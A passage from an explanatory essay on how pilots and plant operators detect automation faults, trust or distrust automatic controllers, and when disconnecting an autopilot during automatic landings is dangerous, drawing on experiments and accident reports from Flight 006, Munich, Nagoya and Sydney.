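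With no added warning system, the pilots missed 21 of the 72 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding, but only 2 of the 72 in which it moved the controls wrongly. When they did notice that the autopilot had stopped responding, they took almost 16 seconds on average and had descended 146 feet, compared with about 7 seconds and 68 feet when it moved the controls wrongly. With a general caution light, they still missed 16 of 72 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding. When a panel also lit up to show whether pitch or roll had failed, they missed only 2. The researchers concluded that pilots with only the caution light knew to "worry" but still had to work out what was wrong.

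These figures slightly overstate the warning panel's benefit. The researchers assumed a warning system that never gave a false alarm, and every pilot flew without it first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But they alternated the order of the panel and the light, so practice can't easily explain why pilots did so much better with the panel. This suggests that when an autopilot silently compensates for a fault, an alert should identify what it is correcting for, such as a growing roll to the right, instead of only indicating that something is unusual.

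### Do people notice more by steering or by watching?

The NTSB thought the captain of Flight 006 would probably have been more alert to the imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the growing correction himself. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether manual control makes people more alert to faults.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, describe a study by Laurence Young in which people had to detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls. Some steered the system, while others watched the display of someone else steering. The watchers took between two and five times as long to notice the changes.

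Their own experiment gave a result in the same direction as Young's. Five people either did a tracking task on a screen by hand or watched an autopilot do it, and they had to report when the system's dynamics changed. For example, pushing a stick to one side might move the cursor at a steady speed before a change but make it keep accelerating afterwards. People noticed the changes faster when they were steering, and were only slightly less accurate. With just five people, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

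Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by Pilots of System Failures During Instrument Landings*, tested pilots on simulated landings in low visibility and gusty wind. The pilots noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner when the autopilot was flying than when they flew themselves. Their workload was lowest when they monitored and highest when they flew. Wickens and Kessel, describing Ephrath's landing research, add that pilots also missed fewer failures when monitoring. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, reported that detection was better when monitoring in some settings and when flying in others, as described earlier.

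The FAA study found the largest advantage for watching the autopilot over flying by hand. After a pilot caught an autopilot failure, the researchers had him fly pitch or roll by hand, whichever had failed, while the autopilot controlled the rest. At least 20 seconds after the first failure, one of his instruments failed. Pilots missed 24 of 216 instrument failures when flying pitch by hand and 34 of 216 when flying roll. They missed 2 of 216 when the autopilot controlled everything.

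That comparison isn't quite fair to manual flying. Pilots flying by hand had always just dealt with an autopilot failure, or sometimes failed to notice one, while those only watching had not. Some of the extra misses may therefore come from the distraction of the earlier failure. All the pilots also knew that something would go wrong on almost every approach, so they were probably much more watchful than on an ordinary flight. Even the watchers misidentified or mishandled 27 of the 216 failures, fewer than the 46 and 53 for the pilots flying pitch or roll by hand. Vreuls and colleagues found no difference in how quickly pilots responded to the failures they did notice.

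### Why the experiments disagree

Workload explains part of the reversal. A pilot steering in gusty air has to concentrate on the instruments needed for steering, and has less attention left for a small warning flag elsewhere on the panel. In a laboratory task with one thing to steer and nothing else to look at, steering interferes much less with noticing a fault. Wickens and Kessel tried to test the effect of workload directly by giving people a second tracking task. It made them worse at detecting changes, both when they were steering and when they were watching. But making the second task harder did not make them any worse, so workload alone doesn't explain the reversal very well.

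The type of fault probably matters at least as much. In the studies that favoured steering, the fault changed how the system responded to its controls, which the person using them is well placed to notice. That person knows how hard they pushed the stick and can compare it with what happened. A watcher often can't tell whether the cursor moved because of the stick or an outside disturbance. In Ephrath's landing research, the fault was a drift away from the correct path, and in the FAA's it was a failed instrument. Both showed up on the display, where a watcher had more time to look for them.

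Young's watchers were also at a disadvantage because the person whose display they watched adapted to faults. When the controls changed, that person steered differently and the error on the screen shrank again, which made the fault harder to detect. The autopilot in Ephrath's research did not adapt, so the errors it left on the display were better evidence of a fault.

More recently, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, compared two gradual faults, only one of which showed up on an instrument. Twenty airline pilots took part at Delft, in the Netherlands, in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot met both faults twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other flights mixed in to make the faults harder to recognise. The pilots had to say aloud when they noticed anything wrong.

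In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The pilots noticed after about 20 seconds on average, whether they were flying by hand or monitoring the autopilot. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the drop on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, only 7 did, and the other 13 first felt or saw the aircraft move. Monitoring seems to have given the pilots more time to look at the gauges, which made up for not having their hands on the controls.

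In the other scenario, ice built up and the nose tended to rise, with no obvious sign on any display. The autopilot compensated to hold altitude, moving the simulator's control column steadily forward until, after 92 seconds, it could go no further. The pilots took 78 seconds on average to notice the problem on autopilot and 70 seconds when flying by hand, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand.

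### Hands on the controls

Whether the pilots were touching the column mattered more than whether they were flying the plane themselves. In the icing scenario on autopilot, 11 of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem before the stall, compared with one of the other seven. Those with their hands on the column noticed about 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose whether to hold it, so those who did may have been more careful in general. But 12 of the 20 named the moving column as their first clue, which makes a direct effect likely.

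Feeling the wheel move helps pilots less when another clue is easier to notice. In the engine scenario, the autopilot turned the wheel 30 degrees in a minute, and again 13 pilots had their hands on it. None of them mentioned the wheel as their first clue, presumably because they had already noticed the problem from the engine gauge or the airspeed.

These results also help explain why nobody noticed the wheel turning on Flight 006, or on the other aircraft before its fuel leak was discovered. A slowly turning wheel is easy to overlook unless somebody is holding it. On some newer aircraft the controls don't move with the autopilot, so a pilot can't feel it compensating and depends on a display to show how much correction it is applying. Van den Eijkel and colleagues report that many of the pilots' employers advise them to keep their hands near the controls below 10,000 feet, but this advice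 is much less useful if the controls stay still.

### People compensate silently too

Two of the Delft pilots were flying by hand and still didn't notice the ice until the stall. The researchers think the pilots had been pushing the column forward or adjusting the trim without realising it. The autopilot does the same thing, and in both cases the aircraft stayed level and nothing on the display looked wrong.

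Wickens and Kessel had anticipated this almost fifty years earlier. A person who is steering can detect a fault through the error they see or the extra effort they feel. The more completely they adapt, the smaller the error becomes, until effort is the only evidence left. But when sight and feel conflict, people tend to go by what they see. Someone who adapts for long enough may also come to regard the new effort as normal, which makes the fault harder to detect over time. So flying by hand only partly solves the problem of silent compensation. It works best when the correction grows quickly enough to feel strange before the pilot gets used to it.

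Some of the Delft pilots got around this problem by briefly removing their own correction. When they suspected a fault, they stopped trimming, took all pressure off the column and watched what the aircraft did. The captain with the leaking fuel tank had done much the same when he had the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began to roll. Removing the correction lets the crew see the movement it was hiding. This is a sensible check at 35,000 feet, when the imbalance is still small and someone is ready to take control, but it could cause an accident close to the ground or after the autopilot has reached its limit.

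## Why do people switch automation off when the pressure is high?

The captain of Flight 006 switched off an autopilot that he still trusted, because he wanted the nose down faster. Leveson's claim is about people who disconnect automation because they have lost confidence in it. The two kinds of disconnection look the same on a flight recorder, so we can't tell from a count of disconnections how often people act out of distrust.

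Operators don't always use automation they trust or switch off automation they doubt. Lee and See point out in their review, *Trust in automation*, that an operator may trust a controller and still not use it, because there isn't time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A tired pilot may doubt an autopilot but leave it on because flying by hand would be worse.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Colleen Patton and Christopher Wickens reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. They found that people who trusted automation more were not much more likely to depend on it. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use did. A supervisor's loss of trust is therefore weak evidence that they are about to switch the automation off.

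### The pasteurisation plant

People will also often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves "exceeds their trust" in the automation's ability to do it, according to *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016). The best-known account of this comes from John Lee and Neville Moray.

Lee and Moray tested people on a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to make it safe. Three automatic controllers each ran part of the plant, and the operator could take over from any of them. The experimenters introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust in the controllers. In the first experiment, published in 1992, trust changed gradually, and even a brief fault affected it for several runs. Lee and Moray came to think, from how the operators dealt with the faults, that operators weighed their trust in the controllers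 against their confidence in running the plant by hand.

Lee (1992) tested this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, using a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers, and a further experiment with different faults supported it. These figures are high for human behaviour, but the bias term makes them less impressive. It matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so some of the fit comes from knowing which people like automatic control.

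Suppose an operator rates trust in a controller at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at 6, and leaves the controller on. A fault lowers trust to 5, below self-confidence, so the operator takes over. If trust then recovers by half a point per run, it will pass 6 on the third run and the operator will turn the controller back on. But an operator who dislikes switching, and does it only when the two ratings differ by at least one point, will wait until the fourth run, when trust reaches 7.

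The example assumes that trust recovers while the controller is off. Often it won't, because the operator can't see the controller work when it isn't running. An operator who wrongly switches off a good controller may therefore never discover the mistake, while one who trusts a bad controller too much will eventually see it fail. So one fault at the wrong time could make an operator avoid a controller for much longer than is justified.

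In Lee's last experiment, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust, a response between trusting it and switching it off. This is sensible when there is time, but a busy supervisor has little time for extra checks. A high workload could then force a choice between leaving the distrusted automation running and taking over from it. The plant experiments don't show which people would choose.

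In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two more experiments on a simulated plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they didn't. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components in the same plant.

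Given the finding about harmless errors, making automation more legible may lead supervisors to trust it less. They will see more of what the machine is doing, and so more of its small mistakes, including those that don't matter.

Muir and Moray also reported that trust was based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and later on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was a better predictor of overall trust than faith or predictability. So it's unclear how much people trust a new system before they have seen it work, but the disagreement doesn't affect the finding that visible incompetence reduces trust.

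Nobody in these plants could be hurt. The comparison between trust and self-confidence also explains less about someone who is low on both. Lee and See mention a driving study in which people distrusted automated hazard signs and had little confidence in their own judgement. The researchers called this a double bind, and it increased the drivers' workload. A pilot who no longer believes the autopilot and hasn't landed by hand in months may be in a similar position.

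### Switching off without an emergency

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the rejection of useful automation "disuse", in contrast to "misuse", which is relying on automation when one shouldn't. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected the automatic controllers. Disuse is broader than wrong intervention because it includes automation that nobody ever switched on.

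One operator, who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, told Zuboff about feeling uncomfortable away from them. This is close to what Leveson has in mind, because the operator could no longer follow the process. But the discomfort came from losing familiar cues, and slowing the computer down would not have brought them back.

False alarms are another common cause of disuse. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false ones, which is reasonable up to a point. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled out this effect. People's reliance on a warning system can therefore depend on what colleagues say about it as well as on how accurate it has been.

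Bainbridge gives an example of disuse with no obvious connection to faults. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She uses the example to make a point about skill rather than distrust. Operators who have kept up the skill of running the plant know they can take over well if necessary. If they only monitor, they have a boring job with a lot of responsibility and no chance to acquire the abilities it requires. Skill also brings status inside and outside the plant, and operators lose some of that status when their job is reduced to monitoring.

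She doesn't give the operators' own reason or say whether the plant ran any worse, and there is no sign of an emergency. If anything, the detail about the managers suggests that the operators switched to manual when nobody was around to stop them. This is one anecdote, useful mainly as a warning against assuming that every switch to manual reflects the operators' judgment of the machine.

Airline pilots also switch automation off when the pressure is low, and this is accepted practice. In *Safe work practice*, Wahl, Evjemo and Lind (2023) interviewed 15 Norwegian airline pilots. Many said they leave the autopilot off to keep up their skills and confidence. They also said that hand flying was the fun part of the job, and that it was best in good weather with two well-rested pilots.

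### How much does one visible mistake matter?

Outside control rooms, the best-known evidence on rejecting a machine comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five studies in which people could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted how well business students would do in some studies, and ranked American states by number of airline passengers in others. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on practice cases, some made practice forecasts, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether to stake the bonus on the model's forecasts or a human's.

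People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than the human forecasters. This was true even of people who had watched it beat them. They seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more readily than the model's, perhaps because people expect a machine to be nearly perfect but expect a person to make occasional mistakes, and so judge the same error more harshly when a machine makes it.

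This resembles the pasteurisation plant, where even a harmless fault reduced trust. But the forecasters chose in advance which method to use for a whole series of predictions. They weren't short of time, had no other task, and couldn't cause an accident by choosing the human forecast. The experiments show that a visible error can make people reject a better machine, but not that people do this more under pressure.

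Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found no difference in how far people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared only once people knew the adviser and had seen it err. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting. Supervisors are usually in that position, because they are trained people comparing a machine's decision with their own.

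Dietvorst and his colleagues also found a partial remedy. In a 2018 paper, they reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it hardly mattered how small the permitted adjustment was. People apparently wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to replace the model, and a button that can only disconnect the automation entirely doesn't give them that.

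### Sinaiko's finding about load

The most direct support for the idea that people take over when they are busy is a 1972 remark by H. Wallace Sinaiko, which Bainbridge quotes. People seemed willing to leave most of the "assignment responsibility" to the computer when loads were light, but they "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. Bainbridge gives no numbers and doesn't describe the task.

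The task was probably Cornfield, an air-defence simulation at the University of Illinois. Its computer decided which interceptor aircraft to send after which incoming bomber, and called each pairing an assignment, the word Sinaiko uses in his remark. In 1958 his laboratory tested Cornfield with varying amounts of human intervention. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) reports that the system generally did very well, with or without people stepping in. If this was the experiment behind the remark, the extra overrides under heavy load had no large effect on how well the defence performed.

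The 1960 experiments show how heavier load affected the automation, but they had no human operators, so they can't show how often people override the computer.

| Fully automatic runs | 22 targets | 37 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets shot down, 3 interceptors | 68% | 57% |
| Targets shot down, 6 interceptors | 91% | 85% |
| Weapon assignments per run, 5 interceptors | 29 | 68 |

With more targets, the computer shot down a smaller share of them and let more bombers through. When it had five interceptors and the number of targets rose by about two thirds, it also made more than twice as many assignments, because it kept reconsidering which interceptor should go after which target.

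A person watching Cornfield under heavy load would have seen the computer perform worse and change its assignments more often. Either could make someone step in, regardless of how busy they were. The operators may have overridden it because they felt under pressure, because bombers were getting through, or because they could no longer follow the assignments, as Leveson's rule would predict. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that made the operators busier without changing how the computer behaved.

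Overriding an assignment is also a much smaller step than disconnecting the automation. An operator who sends a different interceptor after one bomber leaves the computer in charge of the other assignments, while a pilot who disconnects an autopilot takes over everything it was doing. Even if Sinaiko's finding is right, people might correct a machine more often when their workload is high and still be reluctant to switch it off.

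### Busy pilots often do the opposite

The Norwegian pilots described almost the opposite pattern. They said the main purpose of automation was to reduce their workload in busy phases of a flight, so that they could plan and deal with surprises. One first officer recalled a short winter flight in bad weather when the crew engaged the autopilot as soon as they could after take-off. A captain said that after a 14- or 15-hour day he would rather let the automation fly and keep some capacity for an emergency.

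Social pressure also discouraged pilots from flying by hand. When one pilot flies by hand, the other has more to do, and some of the less experienced pilots said they were reluctant to impose this on a captain. Experienced pilots also told Wahl and colleagues that younger colleagues hesitate to override the automation when something surprises them, and start programming it when flying by hand would be best. One young first officer, confused while climbing away from an abandoned landing, struggled with the controls and tried to switch the autopilot on. The first officer seems to have trusted the autopilot more than their own flying, as Lee and Moray's account would predict.

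These are self-reports from only 15 pilots, who may have described what they think is good practice rather than what they did. They may also be more likely to remember times when automation helped than times when they took over in a hurry. But the interviews show that professionals under pressure can regard switching the automation on as the cautious choice.

Experiments on monitoring support this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The people were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task,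 they caught nearly all of them in either case.

The researchers called this complacency, though some of it may be good sense. If a system has been working steadily and two other tasks need attention, it is reasonable to look at it less. But the people whose system was consistently poor did badly too, so they weren't simply adjusting their attention to how much the system needed.

People also accept wrong answers from automation, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a simulated flight task and had others rely on the instruments alone. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation plainly contradicted the instruments, students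 followed it about two thirds of the time. They had been told that the instruments were completely reliable and the aid was not.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies of automatic systems that detect or diagnose problems. They found that the automation's reliability affected people's performance more when their workload was high, probably because busy people relied on the automation more, so they gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong.

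### Noticing less and disconnecting more

The complacency experiments measured whether people noticed a fault, while Sinaiko described how often people stepped in, so their findings contradict each other less directly than they seem to. For distrust to make a supervisor switch the automation off, the supervisor has to notice something odd and then decide to take over because of it.

Suppose that in a quiet period a supervisor notices 80 percent of the odd things an automatic system does and switches it off after a quarter of those, or 20 percent of the total. In a busy period, the supervisor notices only 40 percent but, with no time to investigate, switches the system off after half of those, which is again 20 percent of the total. The supervisor has become both more complacent and quicker to switch the system off, but an experimenter who counted only how often it was switched off would conclude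 that pressure had no effect.

The busy supervisor in this example also makes worse decisions, because they have less time to find out whether an oddity is harmless. Pressure could therefore increase both missed faults and wrong interventions. That would fit Leveson's concern better than either literature does alone, but it is a guess. Testing it would require an experiment that measures noticing and taking over separately, at different levels of load, with both real faults and harmless oddities.

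### What tips people one way or the other

Supervisors' confidence in their own manual skill probably matters most. Under pressure, a supervisor with several tasks is likely to do each of them worse by hand, but may not realise it. Someone who does realise it will tend to leave the automation on, like the captain at the end of a long day. An expert is more likely than a novice to take over, and is more often right to do so. Taking over is risky when the person's confidence comes from years of manual practice that has since lapsed. Bainbridge points out that a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced after a long time spent monitoring, and could set the process swinging back and forth by taking over.

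People tend to switch automation off when they see it make an error, or what looks like one. The same person could leave a failing autopilot on for two minutes and switch off a working one in two seconds, because a silent failure gives no reason for distrust, while correct behaviour that looks odd can lose the supervisor's trust. The autopilot on Flight 006 failed silently, so its supervisor had no reason to distrust it until very late.

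The effect of high stakes is harder to determine, because they give a supervisor more reason both to distrust a doubtful machine and to fear their own mistakes. Feeling responsible for the outcome may affect which concern is stronger. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, described by Lee and See, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over when people believed their partner was a machine. The researchers suggested that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. A supervisor who expects to take the blame either way might prefer to have been in control, but could just as naturally fear having switched off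 something that was working.

People who are short of time tend to choose whichever course is quicker. If the autopilot is already flying the aircraft, a busy pilot will usually leave it alone because it needs no input. But if the plan changes and the autopilot needs reprogramming, flying by hand may be much faster. The Norwegian pilots gave the example of dodging birds on an approach. Wahl and colleagues also report that experienced pilots would sometimes disconnect the autopilot and let the automation "catch up". Pressure alone doesn't predict what these pilots will do, because the automation can either save them work or add to it.

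People therefore tend to switch automation off under pressure only in certain conditions, and this is probably not their usual response. When nothing looks wrong, busy people mostly watch the automation less and go along with it. They become likely to switch it off when they have seen it do something they can't explain, believe they could do better themselves, and can take over faster than they could check. The evidence for each of these conditions is reasonable, but the evidence for the combination is thin, because laboratory studies of trust rarely put people under real pressure and studies of load rarely gave them much reason to take over. These experiments support little more than Leveson's claim that people "may" switch automation off under pressure.

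## What happens when pilots disconnect during an automatic landing?

Leveson gives a critical point in an automatic landing as an example of a hazardous moment to disconnect. The danger depends on the aircraft's height, how much the pilots can see, and what they do next.

### How an automatic landing works

An aircraft making an automatic landing follows two radio beams, which together form the instrument landing system, or ILS. The localiser marks the runway's centreline, and the glideslope marks a descent path, usually at 3 degrees. According to a report on a 2011 incident at Munich by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the localiser's signal comes from an antenna beyond the far end of the runway and carries two tones. One is stronger to the left of the centreline and the other to the right, so the difference in their strength shows how far the aircraft is from the centreline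 and on which side. The autopilot steers to keep that difference at zero.

On the Boeing 777 in that incident, the autopilot follows the beams down to about 50 feet and then begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent. Between 50 and 25 feet, the automatic throttles bring the engines to idle. During the roll-out after touchdown, the autopilot uses the rudder and nose wheel to keep following the localiser along the runway. The pilots watch all of this and can disconnect the autopilot at any point. They can also go around, adding power and climbing away to try again or land elsewhere. On the 777, they can press a button on the thrust levers to have the autopilot fly the go-around.

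Metal objects near the antennas, including other aircraft, can bend the beams. When the weather is bad enough, controllers keep the areas around the antennas clear and leave bigger gaps between aircraft. In better weather they don't, because pilots can normally see the runway before they land. But crews also make automatic landings in better weather, sometimes for practice and sometimes because their airline recommends it, and the autopilot may then be following a beam that controllers aren't protecting.

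Autoland systems also differ in how they respond to equipment failures. If a system has two autopilots and they disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system disconnects. It leaves the aircraft in balance, and the pilots have to take over. Engineers call this fail-passive. With three autopilots, two can outvote the third and the landing continues, which is called fail-operational. A pilot who disconnects a fail-operational system at the first sign of a fault may be giving up a landing that the remaining equipment could have finished. Neither design protects against a bent beam, because all the autopilots receive the same wrong signal and so agree.

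### How much time there is

An aircraft descending at 3 degrees with a ground speed of 132 knots loses 700 feet a minute, or nearly 12 feet a second. At that rate, it descends 200 feet in about 17 seconds and 100 feet in under 9.

Most approaches in poor visibility have a decision height, at which the pilots must go around unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights. The German rules that the BFU cites set these limits:

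| Category of approach | Lowest decision height | Shortest runway visibility | Time to the ground at 700 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 m | 17 seconds |
| II | 100 feet | 300 m | under 9 seconds |
| IIIa | 50 feet | 200 m | about 4 seconds |
| IIIb | none | 75 m | – |

The flare adds a little time. At Munich, the 777 took about seven seconds, instead of four, from 50 feet until its first wheels touched down.

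Looking for the runway also lets the pilots check the autopilot without relying on the radio beams. The lower the decision height, the later that check comes and the less they can do if it reveals a problem. At 132 knots with 200 metres of visibility, a pilot landing by hand would see only three seconds ahead.

To take over safely, a pilot has to notice the problem, decide what to do, take the controls and steady the aircraft. Going by the average height losses in the FAA's 1968 simulator study, a pilot whose autopilot began moving the controls wrongly at 200 feet would notice with 132 feet left to recover. If the autopilot stopped responding instead, the pilot would notice with 54 feet left. At 100 feet, the pilot would have 32 feet left after noticing the first kind of failure, but would reach the ground before noticing the second. The researchers concluded that pilots have no time for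 complicated decisions at 100 feet.

Even a pilot who notices a problem immediately may be too late. The Dutch Safety Board's *Hard landing after automatic approach at Amsterdam Airport Schiphol* (2016) describes an October 2014 landing in which the crew of an Embraer 190 thought they had set the aircraft up to land automatically. They had left a selector knob in the wrong position and lowered the flaps too far, so the autopilot was set to fly the approach but not to flare. At about 50 feet, the captain noticed that the nose wasn't coming up. He pulled back on the control column, and the force disengaged the autopilot when the aircraft was less than 9 feet above the runway. At the aircraft's approach speed and with the reported tailwind, the descent from 50 to 9 feet would have taken about three and a half seconds. The aircraft hit the runway hard enough to damage a landing-gear door rod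 and a flap rod, but nobody was hurt.

The captain was watching for a specific movement at a specific height, which makes a problem about as easy to notice as it can be. The display had shown the wrong setting for more than a thousand feet, but the setting was valid for a manual landing, so no error message appeared. It was also the setting both pilots were used to seeing, because they normally landed by hand. The airline had similar hard landings in 2009 and 2015. In the 2015 case, the pilot flying expected an automatic landing while the pilot monitoring expected a manual one.

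### Disconnecting by accident

In June 2006, the commander of a Boeing 737 cargo flight accidentally switched off a working autoland about 400 feet above the ground. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes what followed in its *Report on the Accident to Boeing 737-300, Registration OO-TND* (2008).

The crew were flying overnight from Liège to London Stansted when unexpectedly poor weather made them divert to East Midlands Airport, where conditions required a category IIIa approach and an automatic landing. At about 530 feet, a controller passed on a message that the company would prefer them to go to Liverpool. The commander, who was also the pilot flying, disconnected both autopilots while trying to reply. He tried to switch them back on, but only one engaged, in a mode that responds to the pilot's pressure on the controls instead of following the landing system's radio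 beams.

The aircraft drifted left and began to descend quickly. The commander started a go-around only after an automatic warning sounded, somewhere between 87 and 59 feet, and he saw green grass ahead. The aircraft hit the ground about 90 metres to the left of the centreline, lost its right main landing gear and became airborne again. The crew then made an emergency landing at Birmingham.

The autopilots had been working properly, and the commander still trusted them. The accident supports Leveson's view that an automatic landing is a bad time to disconnect, but it doesn't show that pilots disconnect because they distrust the automation.

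It also shows how much depends on what the pilots do next. The crew had to go around after losing both autopilots below 500 feet on this kind of approach. If they had done so immediately, they would probably have lost only some time and fuel. At a normal rate of descent, they would have had about 27 seconds between 400 feet and the highest point at which the warning could have sounded, but they probably had less because the aircraft was descending faster. The commander spent some of that time talking to the controller and trying to get the autopilots back. The co-pilot didn't call for a go-around until after the aircraft had hit the ground. The investigators thought he hadn't understood that he was allowed to, and that tiredness may have affected both pilots.

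A wrong disconnection is therefore fairly harmless in clear weather, when the pilot can land by hand, and it needn't be dangerous in fog if the crew go around promptly. It becomes much more dangerous when they carry on in fog or can't safely go around. Australian Aviation's *Qantas A330 autoland emergency at Perth* describes a crew close to that position. They arrived in darkness and fog with 30 minutes of fuel above their minimum reserves, and they couldn't reach another airport. Visibility was about 400 metres, and the runway wasn't approved for landings in less than 800. They declared an emergency and made a safe automatic landing. If they had lost confidence in the autopilot near the ground, they would have had to land by hand with about six seconds' view ahead, or go around with little fuel.

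### Fighting an autopilot that is still engaged

At Munich in November 2011, the crew of a 777 wanted the autopilot to stop what it was doing but didn't press the disconnect button. Visibility was 2 kilometres and the cloud base was at 300 feet. That was good enough for an ordinary category I approach, but the airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in those conditions. The crew didn't tell the controller they were making one. The controller was clearing a backlog of departures and let a small jet take off ahead of them. As the 777 crossed the start of the runway, the departing jet was in front of the localiser antenna and disturbed the beam.

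All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same disturbed signal, so the crew got no warning. At about 30 feet, they noticed the aircraft was banking and drifting left. The captain called for the flap setting used in a go-around and, by his account, pressed the go-around button. But the left wheels touched down at about the same moment, which disables the go-around mode on this aircraft. The crew didn't realise the button no longer worked.

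The autopilot was still engaged and steering left. About two seconds after touchdown, the captain began to push the right rudder pedal, but this had no effect. Seven seconds after touchdown, the aircraft ran off the left side of the runway at 123 knots. The co-pilot began pushing too at about that time. Three seconds later, the force on the pedals disengaged the autopilot. The rudder then responded fully, and the aircraft swung about 40 degrees to the right, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt.

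Pressing the disconnect button would have given the pilots control of the rudder. The BFU thought they didn't disconnect in time because the captain had prepared for an automatic go-around. He may have needed only a second or two to change that plan, but he had to do it while the aircraft was drifting off the runway for no reason he could see. When the autopilot finally disconnected, the pilots already had the rudder hard over. The disconnection at Munich suddenly let the pilots' own correction take effect, whereas on Flight 006 it had suddenly removed the autopilot's correction.

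A China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in April 1994 after its crew fought the autopilot. The first officer was flying the approach by hand, not making an automatic landing. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever as the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above the glideslope. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which raised the nose because it was still in go-around mode.

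According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward on the captain's instructions to get back down to the glideslope, although the wheel resisted strongly. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, to lower the nose. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole tailplane to raise the nose, until the tailplane reached its limit. The crew received no warning that this was happening.

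In the aviation journalist David Learmount's account, when the pilots finally disconnected the autopilot, the elevators weren't powerful enough to overcome the tilted tailplane. An automatic stall-prevention system then added engine power, which pushed the nose up even more. The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first, just short of the runway.

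The pilots were right to want control back. If they had disconnected as soon as the wheel resisted, the tailplane would have been much closer to its normal position. Pushing the wheel instead made the autopilot build up a larger opposing correction, so disconnecting became more dangerous the longer they waited.

### Waiting too long

Other crews saw that something was wrong, or could have seen it, and let the automation continue. Wiener and Curry describe an incident, taken from a cockpit newsletter, in which the glideslope beam bent at 500 feet during an approach and the autopilot pitched the nose down sharply. The pilot was fully aware of this but didn't react until only a pull-up very near the ground could save the aircraft. Wiener and Curry had no further details, so the pilot's reasons are unknown. The pilot may have expected the autopilot to recover by itself, which would often have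 been reasonable, since many beam disturbances last only a few seconds.

A more recent case shows how such a delay can happen. In September 2025, a Boeing 767 freighter was approaching Sydney for a practice automatic landing when two Airbus A380s taxied in front of the glideslope antenna. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU, near Sydney Airport* (2026) reconstructs the approach from recorded data.

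The autopilot detected the disturbed signal and switched to a mode that holds the aircraft steady until the signal recovers. Boeing designed this mode to prevent abrupt movements during brief disturbances. Above 200 feet, the crew get no direct indication of the mode until it has been active for 15 seconds on the glideslope. The delay avoids needless alerts for brief disturbances, but an aircraft on a normal descent loses 175 feet in that time. This aircraft had already lowered its nose when the mode took over, so the autopilot held it in a steep descent of about 1,650 feet a minute.

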